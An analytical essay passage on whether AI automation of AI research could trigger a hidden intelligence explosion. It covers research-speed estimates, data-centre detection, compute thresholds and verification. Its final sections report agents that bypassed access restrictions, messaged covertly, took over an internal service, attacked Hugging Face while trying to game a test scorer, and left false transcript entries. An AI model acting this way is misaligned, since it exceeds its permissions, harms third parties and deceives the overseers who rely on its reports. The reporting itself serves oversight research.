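Their data can't show which version is right. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no record of how much computing the companies used for research. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch's estimate for the same company and year implies about nine dollars of other research computing for every dollar of final training, although the two sources may separate research from training differently. Getting the ratio wrong by a constant factor would matter little, but assuming that the ratio never changed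 also means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and the second version depends on that number. This would incline me to give the −0.10 little weight, but the first version is comparably flawed because it ignores the growing size of the models researchers need to test.

The frontier version raises a real difficulty, because better algorithms move the frontier as well as reducing the compute each experiment needs. The number of near-frontier tests a developer can run therefore stays the same. Developers can get around this by learning from small runs. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. This works less well for the methods that Gundlach and colleagues studied, because their advantage appears only at large scale.

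Cunningham and colleagues suggest a direct test, in which a developer gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a similar survey of the company's researchers. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to keep frontier coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If research speed depended on compute alone, nobody should give up any compute for coding agents, so the answers suggest that labour can partly substitute for compute. But losing 30% of compute for three months is a mild shortage compared with an intelligence explosion, in which cognitive labour would multiply while compute stayed fixed.

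### Whether ideas run out faster than researchers multiply

Even if thinking can replace experiments, each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates how more efficient software could offset this, using the example of a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two such researchers.

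If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. Progress then accelerates and, in theory, becomes infinitely fast after eight months.

Eth and Davidson summarise this in a number r, the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles. Each software doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if r is above one. Davidson's median guess for retraining is that software must double five times before the pace doubles, which corresponds to an r of 1.25.

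Epoch's central estimate of r for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. After adding allowances for post-training and for new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure, Eth and Davidson estimated that r was roughly 1 to 4.

However, these estimates attribute all the progress to people, even though researchers also had more and more chips throughout the period. With the stock of chips fixed, Eth and Davidson cut their range to between 0.5 and 2. This range is a judgement rather than a measurement, and its two ends imply very different futures. If the first doubling takes a month, the next two take two months and four months at 0.5, whereas at 2 an infinite series of doublings would finish in about three and a half months.

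Forethought concedes in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing, because some of them need scale. That would halve r, which Forethought accepts "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". An r of 1.25 would fall to about 0.6, well inside the range where progress fizzles out.

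Software progress that slows down over time can still be fast at first. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software improves about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson think this gain might be comparable to a year of recent progress from software and hardware together, but it would start from systems that could already do all AI research.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to speed itself up. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. In their model this requires

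(g_A / g_R) × ε₁ × ε₂ > 1

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1. The last term, ε₂, is how much a model's ability rises when algorithms improve. Its estimated value is 6.5, with ability measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. At that value, tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about seven points.

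The middle term, ε₁, is the proportional increase in research effort that one extra point brings. Nobody has measured it, so Cunningham and colleagues worked out how large it would have to be:

1 × ε₁ × 6.5 > 1, so ε₁ > 0.15

To reach the threshold, each point must therefore make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15%. At the threshold, the seven points gained from a year of better algorithms would triple research effort, which would be enough to bring another threefold improvement without more people or chips.

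They compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see how close developers are. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. That works out to a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, a year of better algorithms would less than double research effort, which needs to triple.

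Cunningham and colleagues call the result reassuring, but it depends heavily on the estimates used. The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would give only 4% a point. Productivity at a task also overstates the effect on research overall, because labour is only one of the inputs to research. But if algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guessed in February 2026, the first term rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold lately, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months.

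The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI went from little use to a great deal of use. If, hypothetically, productivity doubled over the last four of the 16 points, the recent return would be 19% a point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

A loop in which AI speeds up AI research might not last if it began. AI may become very good at improving one part of training while another part barely changes, and the slow part would limit the total gain, as in Amdahl's law. The loop could also speed up progress on tasks with checkable answers, such as tuning AI code, without speeding up messier work.

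### What the laboratories have measured

AI's early improvements to its own training were small. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that searches for better algorithms, cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1%, a result that Whitfill and Wu cite. That saves 22 hours on a 90-day run, and it would take 69 such gains to halve the run.

Agents have since taken on much more of the work. At OpenAI, their estimated success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

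Giving agents more computing power doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries. In an experiment by METR that Cunningham and colleagues describe, an agent tried to speed up training in the NanoGPT contest. It found its first improvements cheaply, but progress roughly levelled off after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 per 1% speedup, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agent's results come from a single run.

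The speed-up that matters for a whole company is how much faster its models improve. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic put its speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since put the figure at about two. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They tentatively attribute about 80% of the current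 acceleration to AI.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

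METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is evidence against the strictest version of the argument from chips, in which progress can only follow the size of training runs. But it doesn't show how much experimental compute contributed, and the AI assistants run on chips too. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Its reasoning would bear directly on this dispute, but readers can't see it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

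A doubled pace also does not show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic's inputs were still growing. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The 15% threshold is meant to test whether it compounds.

Staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months before with an earlier model. Their answers are hard to take literally, because measured progress only doubled. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and had found in other research that people answer such questions poorly. Taken literally, the answers would pass the threshold if the newer model scored fewer than five points higher.

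These gains don't necessarily contradict the experiment by Narayanan, Kapoor and their collaborators, in which reviewers rejected both papers that AI agents had written. Those agents worked alone on open-ended questions, whereas METR measured progress on well-specified tasks at a company where people still direct the research. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The models of Davidson, Eth and Houlden start only once AI can replace a research team, but AI can evidently double the team's pace before then.

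### Data as a second limit

Models also need training data, and the supply of good human writing is limited. Forethought argues that this will slow a software intelligence explosion without stopping it. The quantity of data matters least, because better software achieves the same ability with less data and less compute, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments.

Data quality is a bigger problem. Developers now improve their data by filtering it, paying experts for demonstrations and building practice tasks from software that people wrote. These methods all draw on what people already know. An AI system better than any expert would have to create better examples from scratch.

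A related problem is that automated researchers might be worse at using methods they invent than methods people invented. Today's models can work with the transformer partly because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. If AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist at first, and current models learn poorly from a handful of papers.

Forethought mainly argues that these handicaps slow every step by about the same proportion. Suppose the first step of an explosion takes two months and each later step takes 75% as long as the one before, so the whole explosion lasts eight months. If data problems make every step 50% longer, the explosion lasts twelve months, but each step is still shorter than the one before. Forethought thinks it unlikely that data problems would more than double the length of an explosion.

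The argument fails if the handicap grows. If data problems lengthened each step by a third more than the step before, they would exactly cancel the acceleration in this example. Forethought gives reasons to expect the handicap to stay steady, but nobody has trained a model far enough beyond human experts to check.

Tom Reed objects in Transformer that AI systems will lack the data to master AI research in the first place. Much of the skill, such as judging which experiment is worth running or coordinating dozens of projects at once, is in researchers' heads, and some of the necessary knowledge depends on studies that no one has done. Learning more efficiently doesn't help if the data doesn't exist. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. In his scenario, collecting enough recordings would take months, and the first attempt to train on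 them would fail. He thinks delays like this could stretch a takeoff by several years.

The TSMC example is weaker than it looks, because a software intelligence explosion doesn't require AI to make chips. In AI research, the experts work in the same building as the people training the models, and every failed task shows what to teach next. Even so, Forethought concedes much of Reed's point. It accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there is plenty of code to learn from but few examples of good research judgement. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice tasks for AI developers, told Transformer that this work depends on scarce experts and that rushing it will "just produce slop".

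Developers can make some of the missing data by having models think for longer and keeping the best results, but this takes computing power. Transformer cites some guesses that data generation already uses around 20% of developers' computing power. The more an intelligence explosion relied on data that AI systems made for themselves, the fewer chips those systems would have left for experiments.

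## What outsiders can see of data centres and training runs

Training runs and the experiments that precede them need chips, and large numbers of chips need a building, a power supply and cooling. The argument that retraining rules out sudden, hidden self-improvement relies on outsiders noticing these things. Outsiders do notice the largest sites and can measure them fairly well from public sources, but finding out what the chips are doing is much harder.

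### What a large site reveals

Building a data centre involves ordering chips, applying for permits, arranging a grid connection and clearing land, so there are signs of it long before the first training run. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which still gives outsiders many months of notice.

Permits are often the richest source of information about a data centre. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its backup generators burn diesel, and the application lists how many there are and the power of each. Satellite images then show whether the company is building what it applied for. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts who had read about Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county until they found a large patch of cleared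 land. They recognised the buildings there by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. Analysts can tell a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

Cooling equipment also gives an estimate of power, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat:

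IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Epoch uses a data centre's cooling capacity to estimate its IT power, the power available to the computing equipment, after allowing for heat from other sources such as lighting. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, its analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The cooling-water flow given in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, however, the analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch thinks about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

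Companies disclose a lot about their data centres themselves. Crusoe, which developed the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses, published information about its power capacity and number of chips. Spending also leaves records. Epoch assumes in its cost model that each gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, about two thirds of it for servers and networking, and a company that spends on that scale has to account for it to investors or lenders.

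In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, as the largest operational AI data centre, at about 946 MW. By November, Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first at about 1,037 MW, Colossus 2 second and Stargate Abilene third at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The gaps between the three sites are smaller than the likely errors, so their order is uncertain. The order also depends on the measure, since Epoch still described Colossus 2 as the largest by computing capacity in November.

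The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. These rates imply that computing per megawatt at the record-holding sites grows by roughly 40% a year. A training run of fixed size therefore needs less and less power, even if algorithms don't improve.

Epoch estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where permits are comparatively easy to find, but the approach also works abroad. For example, Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Much of the remaining capacity may be in sites below 100 MW, which attract less press coverage and are harder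 to find but aren't necessarily secret.

### How much power a run needs

Suppose that each chip can do 10^15 FLOP per second, that 40% of this goes into useful work, that a run lasts 90 days, and that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. The power figure is reasonable because *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives 10.2 kilowatts for an Nvidia server with eight H100 chips, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip before networking and storage.

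In 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, one chip does

10^15 × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 160,000 chips and 225 MW. Cooling and other losses would typically add 20 to 40% to peak power demand. A site of this size costs about $8.6 billion under Epoch's cost model. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 320 chips and 0.45 MW, and the equipment would cost about $17 million at the same rate.

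The table extends the calculation to runs of other sizes. The last column gives the time each run would take on the 160,000 chips used by the largest run. A small run couldn't use that many chips efficiently, so the short times measure only how little of a large site's capacity it needs.

| Training compute | For comparison | Chips for 90 days | IT power | Time on 160,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
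| 10^23 FLOP | DeepSeek-R1's post-training | 32 | 0.045 MW | 26 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | a third of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining | 320 | 0.45 MW | 4.3 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | half of GPT-4's final run | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 1.8 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | a fifth of the largest run here | 32,000 | 45 MW | 18 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | a large frontier run | 160,000 | 225 MW | 90 days |

Frontier pretraining needs a site that analysts can find and measure, but fine-tuning doesn't, and neither did most reinforcement learning up to 2025. An ordinary commercial building can supply a run that draws half a megawatt, and a company that already owns a large site can finish such a run there in a few hours or days without adding equipment. Reinforcement learning becomes more like pretraining in this respect if developers scale it up, as xAI says it did for Grok 4, because a run on that scale needs as many chips as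 pretraining does.

So the visibility of training is a good reason to doubt that an unknown group could pretrain a frontier model in secret. But it gives us little reason to think outsiders would notice if a known developer greatly improved a model it already had, as DeepSeek did when it built R1 on V3.

### What a building does not show

Epoch AI's figures show how much power a site could draw, but not how much it is drawing or what for. Under Epoch AI's definition, AI data centres may be used to experiment on, train and deploy models, and one site can do all three at once. Chips used to answer customers' questions one week can be used to train a new model the next, without any change in how the building looks.

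Outsiders often can't even tell which company is using a site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* covers a site with 237 MW of IT power and an estimated cost of $9 billion, close in size to the large run in the example. Epoch estimates its computing capacity and names four types of chip it probably contains, but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Ownership isn't a reliable guide to who is using a site, because companies rent chips from each other under agreements they often keep secret. For example, Epoch lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns.

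Developers can also spread one run over several sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. If the large run in the example were split equally across five sites, each would need 45 MW. Analysts could still find all five, but no single site would look big enough for the run. To recognise the run, they would have to know that the five were working together.

These limits matter most for a software intelligence explosion, which would need few new chips. A developer could train several generations of models, each helping to build the next, while the data centre looked the same from above. Analysts could still estimate the maximum computation, which under the assumptions above is about 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year for a 225 MW site. That maximum would not limit the models' ability in the same way, because better algorithms would get more out of each FLOP.

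### Governing AI through its chips

Many proposals for regulating AI focus on chips because they are easier to find and control than anything else AI developers need, an argument Sastry and colleagues set out in 2024. Large clusters are detectable because of their size and power use. Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm or dataset can copy it again for almost nothing. People can measure computing power by counting chips and looking up their speed. A few companies also dominate the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

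The AI supercomputers that Sastry and colleagues described used up to dozens of megawatts. The largest sites now use well over ten times as much, which strengthens the case that frontier data centres can be detected. Sastry and colleagues also state that finding a data centre doesn't identify the models inside it. Identifying them would require the owner to monitor and report how customers use the chips, which raises privacy concerns.

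Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check what developers are training. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) He notes that training a beneficial model and training a dangerous one look the same from outside, because they need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. In his scheme, each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model's weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a record of every training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and check that the recorded runs produce the saved weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

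Randomly sampling chips works well for detecting large runs. If a forbidden run used 5% of an owner's chips, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip from that run (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). If it used 320 chips out of 160,000, inspectors would need a sample of about 1,500 for the same chance. Shavit didn't try to cover small runs. He excluded fine-tuning and consumer hardware, partly because policing them would mean monitoring personal computers. He also pointed out that once someone has trained a dangerous model, others can copy its weights undetectably.

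Later work fills in the practical details. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, consider how rival states could check each other's use of thousands of chips over several months. They divide the task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the uses a state declares are accurate and within the rules, and that there are no large uses it hasn't declared. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this:

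- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Satellite images appear only as a supplement. All the methods that rely on people could start with relatively little preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear. Technical methods could be much more conclusive, but a determined state could probably get around them until engineers have developed and tested them much further.

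It is uncertain how long countries would need before they could verify rules on AI in data centres, but Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think a serious effort could achieve it within a few years. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that physical inspections can often replace technology that isn't ready. These proposals suggest that governments could learn what a training run is for, but they depend on the owner's cooperation or a law that compels it, and an analyst with a satellite image has neither.

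### Whether analysts could find an undeclared site

States can easily break an agreement that covers only the sites they declare. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and concluded that finding undeclared sites is the measure most likely to fail as violations require less computing. Tracking new chips and monitoring known sites hold up better, because inspectors already know those chips exist.

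They find that outsiders can still detect most sites with at least 10,000 H100 chips or the equivalent, which use about 10 MW. Below that size, data centres look increasingly like ordinary buildings, and there are far more candidates to check. The figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it. Four cases are too few to establish a detection limit, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

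These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say outsiders can't fully rule out deliberately hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

Using the earlier assumptions, 10,000 chips could do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is more than GPT-4's final run took, but only about 6% of the largest run in the example. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would need about 3 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each. An undeclared site could therefore produce a useful model, but the model would be well behind the frontier unless the site's owner had much better algorithms than everyone else. As algorithms improve, the models that can be trained below the detection limit will also get better.

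Counting chips gives a separate check. Analysts have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch's records to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect they could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, which is a very loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A million chips in one place would need 1,400 MW under the same assumptions, more than any site in Epoch's ranking could draw in November 2026, so power supply probably limits a hidden cluster to far fewer chips. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, they would have to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began.

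### Compute thresholds in law

Existing laws depend on developers reporting their own training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so they usually know before training ends that they will pass it. The provider must then assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

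The United States briefly had a similar federal rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and clusters that could do 10^20 FLOP per second, about 100,000 of the chips in the example. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also uses 10^26 FLOP. It requires developers above that level to publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Unlike the EU's rules, the law does not require developers to notify officials when a run passes the threshold.

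In the example, a 90-day run at the European threshold needs about 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW, below the size at which satellite images are known to reveal sites reliably. A run at the Californian threshold needs 45 MW, so analysts could probably find the site, though they couldn't tell how large the run was. In both cases regulators have to rely on the developer's own count, on whistleblowers or on inspections.

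Both laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total training compute, so a developer can't avoid them by moving work from pretraining to post-training. They are less strict about someone who modifies another company's model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, that person normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Post-training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1's would fall far short of that threshold for any frontier model.

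Proposed treaties vary much more. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four would ban training above a fixed limit, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The strictest would also ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP and monitor clusters with the computing power of as few as 16 H100 chips. No one could find a cluster that small from the air, so inspectors would have to track the chips.

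## What outsiders can see of automated research inside a developer

Outsiders can't tell from a data centre's computing capacity whether the research inside has doubled its pace, because unreleased models, post-training runs and AI agents that write research code all use chips the developer already owns.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines internal deployment. This is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model. The paper concludes that, because a software intelligence explosion would need little new hardware, it "may not produce any externally visible warning shots".

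One hypothetical example, from April 2025, is a developer whose agents raise the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to ninefold. At that rate, efficiency triples in six months, so the developer makes a normal year's progress in half the time. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is close to the speedup in the example, though METR measured test scores, not efficiency. Outsiders know METR's figure because Anthropic let METR look at its internal data.

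An acceleration could be hidden from the public, from governments or from much of the developer's own staff. A developer might brief a security agency and tell the public nothing, or its engineers might see something that its executives don't.

### What the public learns, and when

Developers often use a model for months before anyone outside can. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which generates speech, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee said Anthropic had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

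These delays are weak evidence of deliberate secrecy. OpenAI said it spent the six months before GPT-4's release on safety research, risk assessment and further work on the model, and Stix and colleagues commend its caution with Voice Engine. But as research speeds up, a delay of the same length hides more progress from outsiders.

Stix and colleagues expect developers to withhold models from public release more often. If a model can do the work of AI researchers, its developer may earn more by using it to improve the next model than by selling access to it, which would also help rivals catch up.

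Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers about this in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and most of the others came from universities and the wider industry. They report in the abstract that 17 of the 25 expected advanced coding or research systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use at companies or governments. The detailed results are less one-sided. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer about models that can do AI research, half expected developers to keep them internal, a fifth expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government action.

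The two counts may differ because the abstract describes a broader expectation, or because Field and colleagues used an AI model, Claude, to sort the answers for the detailed results. The lower count is easier to check because it comes with a breakdown. Neither is a good estimate of what AI researchers in general believe, since the team invited 182 people and found many participants through personal contacts.

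Participants' reasons are more informative than the totals. Twelve mentioned the advantage of keeping a research tool away from competitors. Ten pointed out that chips used to serve customers aren't available for research. On the other side, ten said that developers need revenue and must show investors that it is growing. Three doubted that companies could keep such a secret for long when employees change jobs and rivals make the same discoveries.

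A developer can also train a large model, keep it for itself, and sell smaller models that have learned to imitate it, as one participant expected companies to do. Customers would then see products steadily improve without ever using the large model. If chips are scarce, outsiders might notice a large shift towards internal research through higher prices or tighter usage limits, but rising demand could equally cause those.

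Toner and colleagues describe the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Companies have little reason to spend money collecting such data, some of it is commercially sensitive, and they may prefer to publish figures that appeal to investors. Outsiders heard one direct example of AI helping to make better AI as an anecdote at the workshop behind Toner and colleagues' report, where an employee of a leading developer described using internal AI tools to build around a thousand practice environments for training future models.

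### What a developer's own staff can miss

Staff have much better access than the public, but some have more than others. Stix and colleagues point out that a developer could open a new model to the whole company, to selected teams or only to a few executives and researchers. In the last case, most employees might know little more about the model than the public does.

Employees can also miss what a model does while they are using it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model's existence was already public, because OpenAI had announced that it had disproved a conjecture in geometry. But during limited, monitored use inside the company, it took unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests had not predicted.

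In one case the model, which OpenAI had not released, was working on a version of the NanoGPT contest that counts training steps, and it found a better way to adjust the learning rate, the size of each change to the weights. It had been told to post the result only on an internal messaging service. Instead it followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to publish their results, and got past restrictions on outside access to do so. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later records built on it. One of these came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest.

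OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of actions can lead to an unacceptable result even if each one is acceptable. When it replayed some of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. The company gave no dates for the failures or the pause, and access had been restored for several weeks by the time the public heard of either.

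On the day that account came out, OpenAI linked its agents to a much more serious failure. Four days earlier, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and still didn't know which model was behind them.

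The agents were taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a more capable research prototype that it had not intended to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without access to the open internet. They found ways to message each other and get online, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

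OpenAI invited two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they sent over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

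The agents were well organised, with one acting as the main coordinator. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents.

The table sets the agents' activity beside what OpenAI's staff had noticed, according to the company's own report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed |
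|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training runs began leaving messages for each other | Nothing reported |
| About 26 May | Some agents reached the internet | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents took control of an internal software service | After an alert, responders found the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
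| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the service fail | Responders discovered the takeover and shut the service down |
| 8 July | After tests resumed, agents set up new message boards | Nothing reported |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and made the link on 20 July |

Some of OpenAI's staff had therefore seen agents exchanging messages nearly eight weeks before the company detected the activity that led it to the attack. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Hugging Face announced the break-in three days before OpenAI noticed anything it connected with the attack. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

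The agents were trying to pass a test by deceiving the scoring program, not to deceive the staff or secretly improve themselves. But their methods could also affect supervision. METR found small-scale false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents made them because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. An employee reading those transcripts to find out what the agents had done would have seen the same false entries.

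OpenAI argues that its product safeguards would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. It had switched some safeguards off for the test to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's argument offers some reassurance about its products, but less about automated research, because the attack began on the company's research systems.

The evidence for the number of agents is stronger than the evidence for what staff knew. METR's team saw the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, though OpenAI supplied them and the team had to rely heavily on AI agents to read them. The team's remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation, so the timeline of what staff noticed depends on OpenAI's account. However, the company had little reason to invent warnings it failed to act on.

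### What governments can find out

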